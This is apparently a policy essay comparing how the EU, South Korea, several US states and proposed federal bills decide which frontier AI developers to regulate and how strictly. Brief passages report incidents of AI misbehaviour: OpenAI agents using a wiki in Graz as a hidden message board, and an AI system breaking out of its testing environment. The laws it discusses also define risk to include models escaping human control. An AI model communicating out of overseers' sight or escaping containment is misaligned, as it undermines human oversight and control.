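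The Commission soon faced a harder case. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because the company had to report without undue delay, and its leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before confirming it publicly. On 11 September, Regnier said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Normally it would first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, which can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding.

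The AI Office may find it hard to use these powers widely. Soares reports that in July it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that called for firm enforcement, wants the office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Most large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI, have signed the voluntary code of practice, which helps them show compliance. Meta has not signed, so it must show compliance another way.

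### South Korea's trigger

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also uses training compute. It has separate rules for "high-performance" AI, defined by training compute, and "high-impact" AI, defined by use. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the science ministry's notice for the implementing decree set the threshold for high-performance AI at 10²⁶ FLOP. That is ten times the EU figure. Companies whose systems exceed it may have to run a risk management plan and protect users throughout the system's life. A system can belong to both categories and carry both sets of duties, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*.

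Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that Korean officials described the safety duties for high-performance AI as a world first. The EU's duties had applied for five months by then, although the Commission could not yet enforce them. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, calls compute thresholds a blunt obligation and argues that the government should instead judge companies by how their systems perform. That is easier to do for a hiring tool, whose errors an inspector can count, than for a rare catastrophe, which regulators need to prevent before it happens once.

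### SB 1047 and the veto

California came close to passing a stricter model-based law in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The bill targeted "critical harms", including cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

Besides the safety plan and the shutdown capability, the bill would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling such harms. Reasonable care is the standard in negligence law, and means roughly what a sensible person in the same position would do. It adapts to new technology without amendment, but a developer may not learn exactly what it required until a court decides. SB 1047 would also have placed duties on companies that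 supply the computing power for large models and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee development.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, said that developers must adopt safety protocols, and accepted that California might have to act without Congress. However, he objected to this bill's targeting criteria and the evidence behind it.

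In vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom argued first that a law on only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of SB 1047, which defined its models by compute and cost and gave no regulator the power to add a smaller one, as the European Commission can. But the natural remedy is to add that power, which would extend the law to more models. The objection is a poor reason for having no rule on the large models unless they are no more dangerous than small ones, which depends on how well compute tracks risk. Anderljung and colleagues wanted other laws to cover the specialised models.

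Newsom's second objection was that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. If this objection is sound, it counts against every model-based rule, because such rules apply however the model is used. It is strongest for harms like biased lending and much weaker for the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because somebody planning a cyberattack may work at home with an ordinary chatbot subscription. The complaint about basic functions is also wrong about the burden. The developer would have written a safety plan for the model as a whole, and a shop using that model to answer customers' questions would have had nothing to file.

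Newsom also wanted a law that was based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading and could keep pace with the technology. This was mostly an objection to the bill and its timing. The federal AI Safety Institute was still developing guidance on national security risks, and California agencies were still studying threats to infrastructure. But the bill could adapt better than the veto message implied, because it let a state agency reset the compute threshold starting in 2027.

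Supporters also thought the message exaggerated the bill's demands. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the required safeguards mostly meant having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. That describes much of the bill but understates the duty of reasonable care. A company that published a weak plan and followed it could still have breached that duty, and the attorney general could have sued.

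Newsom's later conduct suggests that he was willing to accept a compute threshold. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. Its standards also don't depend on whether a model is used in a high-risk setting such as a hospital. The main SB 1047 requirement it dropped was the duty of reasonable care.

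## The case for rules on the largest developers

SB 53 also added a revenue test, which SB 1047 lacked, so two companies can train identical models and have very different obligations to the state. A few months before Newsom signed SB 53, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed going further and removing the model from the trigger for regulation altogether. Dean Ball, the critic of the Texas bill, wrote the paper with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

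Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Research counts if its stated or foreseeable aim is a model, trained on broad data, that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a person. A carmaker that spent $3 billion on software for recognising road signs would therefore not be covered. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and legislators could choose another sum, count only spending on compute, or combine several tests. They estimate that five to ten American companies are working at the frontier.

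Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal specifies which developers the law covers, but not how much it requires of them. The possible requirements they list range from publishing safety information to the operating licences and continuous inspections used for nuclear power stations, and they say they might disagree with each other about how far to go. Rules on the largest developers are therefore light-touch in coverage, but a legislature can make them as burdensome as it likes. Ball and Ramakrishnan would also keep some rules on uses, and they make no proposal for narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims.

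### Risks that belong to the company

Suppose a laboratory's engineers discover a training method that needs a tenth of the usual compute, and a foreign intelligence service steals the description. The thieves have no model, but they can now build one cheaply. A duty to test models before release would do nothing to prevent this. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if legislators tried to write rules for dangerous algorithms, a description precise enough for a statute might itself reveal the secret.

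An employee could also sabotage the laboratory's internal safety systems, or managers could quietly abolish the procedure meant to stop such an employee. If a developer set a powerful model to trade on the financial markets, the risk would depend partly on the staff, strategies and other software around it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe two models that could be dangerous together, even though each might look acceptable in a test. One is a capable autonomous agent without any secret data on biological weapons, and the other is much weaker but has some of that data.

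These examples make a good case for duties that cover the whole company. They do less to support a spending trigger, because a law can select companies by the compute used for their largest model and then regulate everything those companies do. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, and say such a law could be a "sensible, intermediate step". The case for a spending trigger therefore has to rest on the practical problems of measuring compute.

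Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a statute that sets a compute threshold has to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. It also has to specify how to treat models that keep learning while customers use them. The European Commission's guidelines answer some of these questions, but if each American state gives its own answers, the same model could be above the threshold in one state and below it in another. Dozens of small models can also work together while each stays far below any threshold. The reasoning models that appeared from September 2024 made training compute a less reliable guide to ability.

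A trigger based directly on dangerous abilities would not need a proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of such a trigger for now, partly because experts disagree about how to measure these abilities and partly because a developer could avoid being covered by the law by not looking for them.

Counting money is simpler, since a failed training run costs money like any other, but it has difficulties that the paper hardly discusses. An engineer at a search company may split her week between a language model and advertising software, and chips bought this year may run for several more. How these costs are counted doesn't matter for a company that spends $10 billion, but it could decide whether the law applies to one that spends about $950 million.

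### No need to define a new model

Many disclosure rules apply when a developer releases a new model, but it is not always clear what counts as new, because developers also tune existing models, combine them and connect them to new tools. A rule that counted every small change would require constant filings, while one that counted only new training runs could leave a large increase in ability unreported.

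Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, each covered company would have to report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or running. Between reports, it would also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whether the company called the change a new model, an update or a new product. The law would also require up-to-date "model specs", documents that describe how a model should behave, for everything available to the public, but the company could use one document or several.

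Someone still has to judge which decisions are major, and a developer that wants to disclose little will classify few as major. But debating that is more useful than debating whether version 5.1 is a new model, because it concerns what the regulator needs to know.

### Fewer companies to watch

A high spending threshold exempts start-ups and saves the time of government experts, who are scarce. The EU's AI Office has to spread its small staff over more than 30 providers. If it oversaw only five to ten companies, it could examine each one much more closely.

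Ball and Ramakrishnan also think the main job of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to find out how serious the risks are, which explains why they are willing to leave out smaller companies at first. If dangerous new abilities appear first in the most advanced systems, a regulator who wants early warning should watch the companies that build them.

Supporters of a spending threshold expect it to need fewer changes than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. Legislators who know little about machine learning can also understand a company's budget more easily than its training methods. But a fixed sum goes out of date too. If many ordinary companies came to spend $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI, a law with that threshold would cover them until somebody raised it.

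Some opponents of regulation dislike any rule tied to research budgets. An early version of New York's RAISE Act based fines on a company's compute spending and number of staff, and a coalition letter in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* objected that this penalised the resources that drive AI research. A spending threshold creates a weaker version of the same problem. A company spending $980 million would have a reason to delay its next project to stay below the threshold, though probably not a strong one if crossing it only meant having to publish documents.

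### Banks and medicines

American law regulates many banks and insurers as companies, with duties that depend partly on their size, but it approves medicines one product at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to what can go wrong later. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas what a manufacturer does after shipping a pill normally can't make that pill more dangerous. The way companies develop drugs also changes little from year to year.

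They think frontier AI is closer to banking on both points. Attackers keep finding new ways to trick models, and if hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on one system, a single flaw could cause failures across the economy.

The comparison works well for a model that runs on its developer's own computers. The developer can update the model, weaken its safeguards or cut off a customer at any time, so its conduct continues to matter. The comparison works badly for an open-weight model like Llama, because the developer can't control the weights once they are published.

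The two industries also differ less than the paper suggests, because the state regulates both the company and the product in each. Medicines regulators inspect factories and track side effects for years after approval, and Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves note that consumer law covers particular financial products.

Size is also a better guide to potential damage for banks than research spending is for AI laboratories. A bank's size reflects its deposits and loans, which customers and other banks stand to lose if it fails. A laboratory can spend billions on research and have few users. If the concern is that too much of the economy depends on one system, the number of users would be a better trigger for rules, as the Stanford centre suggested during the European negotiation. Research spending makes more sense as a guide to which laboratories might have secrets worth stealing.

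### Subsidiaries and small laboratories

A laboratory that spends $4 billion a year could try to avoid a $1 billion threshold by dividing its research among five subsidiaries with budgets of $800 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with similar arrangements before. Courts sometimes disregard a company's separate legal identity when its owners abuse it, labour law can treat linked firms as one employer, and banking rules take into account who controls whom. They add that a sudden split would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

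This seems a good answer for companies under common ownership, but a weaker one for independent companies that work closely together. For example, a cloud provider might take a minority stake in a laboratory and give it $500 million worth of computing time. The laboratory would have the computing time without having spent the money, and the two companies would not be under common control. A statute would have to specify how to value such deals.

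Ball and Ramakrishnan concede much more on the danger from smaller companies. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, a rule on the largest developers would miss most of the problem. They still think the rule would be necessary, because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own. For the rest of the problem, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". A separate rule on companies might work if only a few smaller firms built the dangerous systems. If many did, governments might restrict who could possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

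California's legislators made a similar admission in *California SB 53* (2025, AGORA's copy). They found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might come to pose "significant catastrophic risk" and that the state might then need another law. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) points to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its latest models at the time fell below the law's compute threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. A model that is easy to hijack can't necessarily cause a catastrophe, but the case shows that a developer below the threshold can still have serious security problems.

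### What California, New York and Illinois enacted

California, New York and Illinois all use the same combination of compute and revenue thresholds, and no state has adopted a trigger based on spending alone. A "frontier developer" has trained a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" has also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, so the laws already address the problem of subsidiaries.

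Any frontier developer must publish basic facts when it releases a model, such as the languages it supports and its intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes human control.

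Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them and protect unreleased weights. With each new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that California lets each company choose its methods but requires it to follow its own framework. In all three states, the fines for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that fails to publish its basic report breaks the law but faces no such fine.

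The duties meet some of what Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted. They cover internal use and company governance, and they require developers to protect weights against insiders as well as outsiders. But they do not explicitly cover stolen training methods, and transparency reports are still due when a developer releases a new or "substantially modified" model. Each developer defines a substantial modification in its own framework, which avoids a rigid legal definition but lets the developer decide which modifications require a report.

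The differences are mostly in timing and supervision:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical incident (24 hours if it threatens life) | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years, plus a share of the office's costs | Every year, plus a share of the agency's costs |
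| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Specific whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Before Newsom signed SB 53, legislators removed the audits planned for 2030 and a duty on operators of computing clusters to collect information about their customers. The duty was still in the bill on 2 September 2025, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). Legislators also narrowed the list of incidents that developers must report. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer need not report the theft, even though the harm may come later. Singer and Phillips-Robins observe that the narrower list reduces the work for companies but could leave governments less able to deal with future harms.

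The Department of Technology must review California's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes. It cannot change the thresholds itself, so a recommendation has no effect until the legislature acts on it.

New York began with a stronger bill and a trigger closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered anyone who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to the New York State Senate. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) explains that the bill would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could then have enforced a safety standard even against a developer that had published everything required.

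Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the text with language from California's law. They removed the ban on deployment and replaced the spending test with a revenue test. They also removed the requirement for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

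New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has some provisions that California lacks. It creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. From January, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement, listing its owners and contacts, to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statute gives the office no power to refuse a developer because its model is unsafe, so this requirement is only a little like a licence, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The office's power to make rules could matter more, since it can consider new reporting requirements without waiting for another law.

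Illinois restored the audits that the other two states had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require them, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement the most significant difference between the three laws.

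Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer may require that the auditor view them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

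### Four developers and four triggers

The choice of trigger matters most for unusual companies. Suppose four developers all sell their products in Europe and California.

Alder is a large laboratory with $10 billion in annual revenue. It spends $8 billion a year on AI research, and its best model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Birch is a start-up with no revenue. It spent $600 million last year and plans to spend the same this year. Last year's spending included $250 million for computing time to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Birch published the model's weights. Cedar earns $5 billion a year and spends $2 billion on general-purpose AI research, but its best model took only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Elm has twelve employees and sells a version of Birch's model that it tuned with 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

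| Developer | EU systemic-risk duties: more than 10²⁵ FLOP | SB 1047: more than 10²⁶ FLOP, costing over $100 million | SB 53's main duties: more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Ball and Ramakrishnan's example: more than $1 billion a year on AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, the large laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Birch, the start-up | Yes | Yes | No, basic duties only | No |
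| Cedar, the big spender | No | No | No | Yes |
| Elm, the small tuner | No | No | No | No |

All four triggers cover Alder, so for a company like this the argument is about what the law should require.

The EU's rules, SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's original bill treat Birch differently because the first two depend on the model and the other two depend wholly or partly on the company. Birch's model may well be as capable as Alder's, and its weights are already public. The EU would require Birch to evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks. SB 1047 would have required a safety plan and reasonable care. New York's original bill would also have covered Birch, because it had spent more than $100 million on compute for a frontier model. Under SB 53, Birch must publish a short factual report and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. That exemption is hard to justify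 if the purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, since a developer's lack of revenue doesn't make its model safer. It is easier to justify as a way of protecting new competitors.

If Birch planned to spend $1.1 billion this year, Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover it at once. The main duties in California's SB 53 would still not apply until Birch's revenue for a full calendar year passed $500 million, however much it spent. If Alder bought a controlling stake in Birch, SB 53 would count Alder's revenue and Birch would become a large frontier developer. A minority stake without control would not change Birch's status. If the price of computing fell by more than 60%, another start-up could train the same model for less than $100 million and escape SB 1047. Legislators had added the cost test to keep ordinary models out of the bill as computing became cheaper, but the test would also have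 excluded some dangerous ones.

Only the spending trigger covers Cedar. Its $2 billion might have gone on salaries, data and failed experiments, with little to show for it. Or its engineers might have found a way to build a leading model with very little compute, a discovery that a foreign government would want to steal. Outsiders cannot tell which, and a duty to disclose would help the government find out without burdening Cedar much, but spending alone would be a poor reason to require a licence. The EU already treats Cedar as an ordinary provider of general-purpose models, and the Commission could still move it to the upper layer, a power that California lacks.

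Elm falls outside all four. SB 53 adds the compute from the original training run to that of any later tuning, so Elm's version counts as a frontier model. But Elm is not a frontier developer, because it did not use more than 10²⁶ operations itself. In Europe, Elm's tuning used about 1/28,000 of the compute needed to reach the Commission's one-third threshold for modified models.

Supporters of each trigger can defend exempting a twelve-person company, as long as someone upstream has assessed the model. Europe requires Birch to assess the model, even though Birch published the weights. California also exempts Birch, so no company has to publish a risk assessment for the model inside Elm's product.

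## How far the rules should go: disclosure, audits or power to stop a release

Suppose Alder, the large laboratory that all four triggers cover, tests its next model and finds that it can guide a novice through some of the harder steps of making a pathogen. Its engineers add safeguards that its managers think are good enough for release. A disclosure law would let Alder go ahead as long as it published how it had tested the model and what it had found. An audit law would also require an outside check. Under binding standards, the government would decide how good the safeguards had to be. A power to stop releases would let it keep the model off the market.

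### Disclosure

Supporters of disclosure argue that little is known about how to measure these risks. If legislators wrote a detailed safety standard for Alder today, they might make a useless test compulsory. A disclosure law instead requires each company to describe its own methods and keep to them, so researchers and officials can compare the methods and learn which ones work.

An expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 called this approach "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The group wanted developers to publish more about their safety practices, and wanted those disclosures checked through outside evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports. SB 53 followed much of this advice but left out the audits, so the checking depends heavily on employees willing to speak up.

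Disclosure bills also have a better chance of becoming law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed.

It is hard to tell what California's SB 53 has achieved since it took effect in January 2026. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. If so, most of the safety frameworks these companies have published this year would probably exist without the law. The main change is that the state can now fine a large developer for breaking its own promises.

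Incident reports would be better evidence, since companies have more reason to keep incidents quiet. But developers send these reports to the state in confidence, and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Until then, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether companies are reporting what they should.

The basic weakness of disclosure is that Alder could follow a bad framework and still comply with the law. It might promise to delay a release only if a model could guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen, and then release one that helped with most of them. It could also start with a strict framework and relax it later. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the new version can be weaker. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the advocacy group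 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that developers can revise their safety commitments "at will". The law plainly allows this, but ARI gives no examples of a company doing it, which weakens its case that this is already a serious problem.

### Audits

An outside auditor can check whether Alder follows its framework, or whether the framework is good enough. ARI calls these compliance assurance and adequacy assurance. Illinois requires only compliance assurance, so Alder's auditor would not have to object if the framework promised too little.

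Even a compliance audit can uncover violations that readers of a company's published framework would miss. For example, the framework might require a test for every model, and an auditor with access to an engineer's records could find that the company skipped the test to meet a launch date.

The harder problem is that the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois forbids payments that depend on the result, but an auditor that gives Alder a bad report may still lose next year's contract. ARI would have developers pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the auditors. It would also make developers change auditors periodically and cap the share of an auditor's revenue from any one developer. With so few companies at the frontier, the cap would have to be high, since even an auditor with three equal clients gets a third of its audit revenue from each.

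ARI thinks no healthy market for such auditors exists yet, and wants government examiners to do the work first. They would test models and inspect the company's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve's standing teams supervise the largest banks. Private auditors could join them once the regulator certified that enough qualified firms existed. Later, each developer would have two auditors for each type of risk, one it chose and one the government assigned, so that a lenient report from one could be checked against the other's. The government would permanently keep doing some examinations and would always judge for itself whether a framework was adequate.

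Having government staff examine the models would deal with much of the conflict of interest, but the government would have to hire people whom the laboratories also want. ARI asks for dedicated funding and special hiring powers for this reason. Without them, the examiners might understand less about the model than the company they were examining.

### Standards set by the government

An auditor asked whether Alder's framework is adequate needs something to measure it against. ARI wants a federal regulator to set minimum standards covering five kinds of risk:

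- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence operations
- loss of control and other failures of autonomous systems

For each, Alder would have to explain how it tested its model and why those tests were sufficient, and specify which results would require a response. If the standard required stronger safeguards against the model helping with pathogens than Alder had planned, Alder would have to add them.

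ARI's proposal would be light-touch in coverage, since it would apply only to companies that had trained a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. But it would place a heavy burden on those companies, which would also have to file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI was automating their own research, and report a major change within four business days. ARI adapted these requirements from the reports that public companies file with the US securities regulator. It worries that automated research could speed up progress so much that the standards would be out of date before the next review.

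The regulator would update the standards on a fixed schedule, but could never accept a smaller margin of safety. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard was practical, the regulator could require it of everyone. These rules would prevent companies from relaxing their promises together when competition got tougher. But a developer would have some reason to keep quiet about a costly safeguard that it did not want to become compulsory. The rule against smaller margins also assumes that the regulator can measure them, which supporters of disclosure doubt.

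ARI would not require approval before each release, but one of its proposed rules comes close. If there is a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, the rule would halt further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved. An examiner who doubted Alder's safeguards could therefore delay the release without first showing that the model was dangerous.

### Approval before release

A licence would go further, because Alder could not release the model until an authority agreed. The usual comparison is with medicines, which a manufacturer cannot sell until it has shown regulators that they are safe and effective. Licensing is attractive when nobody can tell whether Alder's safeguards will hold, because the authority can keep the model off the market until somebody finds out. Under an emergency power, Alder could sell the model until the government had enough evidence to act, a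 difference that matters most for open-weight models.

The comparison with medicines fails because Alder's model has no defined set of uses. A company tests a medicine on patients with a particular disease, so the regulator can weigh the benefit to those patients against the side effects. To weigh the benefits of Alder's model, an official would have to estimate what programmers, doctors, teachers and everyone else would do with it, and then decide whether they could have it. Opponents of licensing call this central planning, because one office would be making a decision for the whole economy with very little of the relevant information.

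The objection is strong against a licence that depends on a model's overall merits, but much weaker against one that depends only on a few severe risks, because an official can check the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with pathogens without knowing how useful the model is to a school. A narrow licence would still cause delay. If developers substantially change their models almost every month, as Dean Ball argued when discussing the Texas bill, a six-month review would finish long after the developer had moved on to another version.

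### What Washington did without a licensing law

The US government started controlling some releases in 2026, although Congress had passed no law for the purpose. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order to set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for Roll Call. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the order sought government access to top models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

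Less than two weeks later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lawfare reported that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and called the result a licensing system in practice. In August ARI wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In November, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reported that officials still would not release information about the reviews.

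These events are poor evidence that disclosure had failed to reveal a danger, because the government has not published the criteria it applied. They do show that a country with only disclosure laws can still regulate strictly. California's SB 53 gives the state no general power to halt a release, but the federal government was able to do so using a law written mainly to control what crosses the border. Anthropic could publish everything SB 53 required and still have to withdraw its models, and no published standard set out in advance what the federal government would accept.

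This could lead supporters of light-touch rules to argue for limiting the executive's powers, and supporters of stricter rules to argue for writing a proper emergency power into law, with a legal test for using it, a deadline and review by a judge. A well-drafted statute could include both the limits and the emergency power.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were already working on such a statute. On 4 June they published a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It combined rules for frontier developers with provisions on subjects such as cybersecurity, education and the energy efficiency of data centres. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could displace all three state frontier laws.

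The draft divided people who worry about AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, based on an AI-assisted reading of all 269 pages, called it the best-drafted federal AI bill to date.

On 23 July the sponsors introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. One of them, Representative Erin Houchin, pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Representative Jay Obernolte said the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced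 AI*).

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, has three tiers, each adding duties to the one below. It counts revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
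| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit of compliance; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Have a licensed verifier assess whether its safeguards are adequate, at least every six months |

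Alder would be in the top tier if its current revenue and spending had lasted for three years. Birch, the start-up, would stay in the bottom tier as long as it had no revenue, however much it spent. If it met the spending requirement, it would enter the middle tier once its revenue across three years passed $50 million. That threshold is much lower than the one in California's law, which requires more than $500 million in a single year.

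The bill would also require developers to report more incidents than California does, including the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and review them every year. This would partly close the gap that lets a developer comply with a weak framework. The same official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The official could therefore make the duties stricter without another law, but could not extend them to developers below the original thresholds.

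### Paying for an honest verifier

The top tier's verifiers would apply a test like the one for medicines, judging whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. This partly exposes the bill to the objection about central planning, since someone has to estimate the benefits of a general-purpose model. But the consequences are milder than under a licence, because the developer could release the model without waiting for the verifier's approval.

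To keep verifiers honest, the FRONTIER Act would have Commerce license them, require them to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and approve their methods. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. It would also have to do so if models the verifier had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had spotted the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. Each report would go to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so Alder could not see the final version first and negotiate a softer one.

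The bill would protect verifiers from claims over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, even if their work was careless. The only exception would be when someone could show by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct had led to death or serious injury. This protection might persuade firms to enter a new and risky business, but ARI argues that it should end once the public depends on private verifiers, because protected verifiers would have too little reason to be careful.

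The bill is also vague about what happens if Alder rejects the verifier's advice. Alder would have 14 days to describe the corrective actions it had taken or planned, and the verifier would then say whether they were adequate. Alder could face fines of up to $1 million a day for denying the verifier access or for misleading Commerce about its response, but the bill sets no separate fine for openly rejecting a recommendation. The government could add requirements for safety frameworks, or wait until the danger was imminent and stop the model.

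### A stop order, step by step

If the verifier concluded that Alder's safeguards had failed and that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have at most 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce. The bill defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as the state laws.

The Secretary could then issue a provisional order, which would take effect when Alder received it. Normally Alder would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. The order could suspend the model completely or restrict only some uses or users. It could also cover development and internal use, so it could stop Alder's own staff from running the model.

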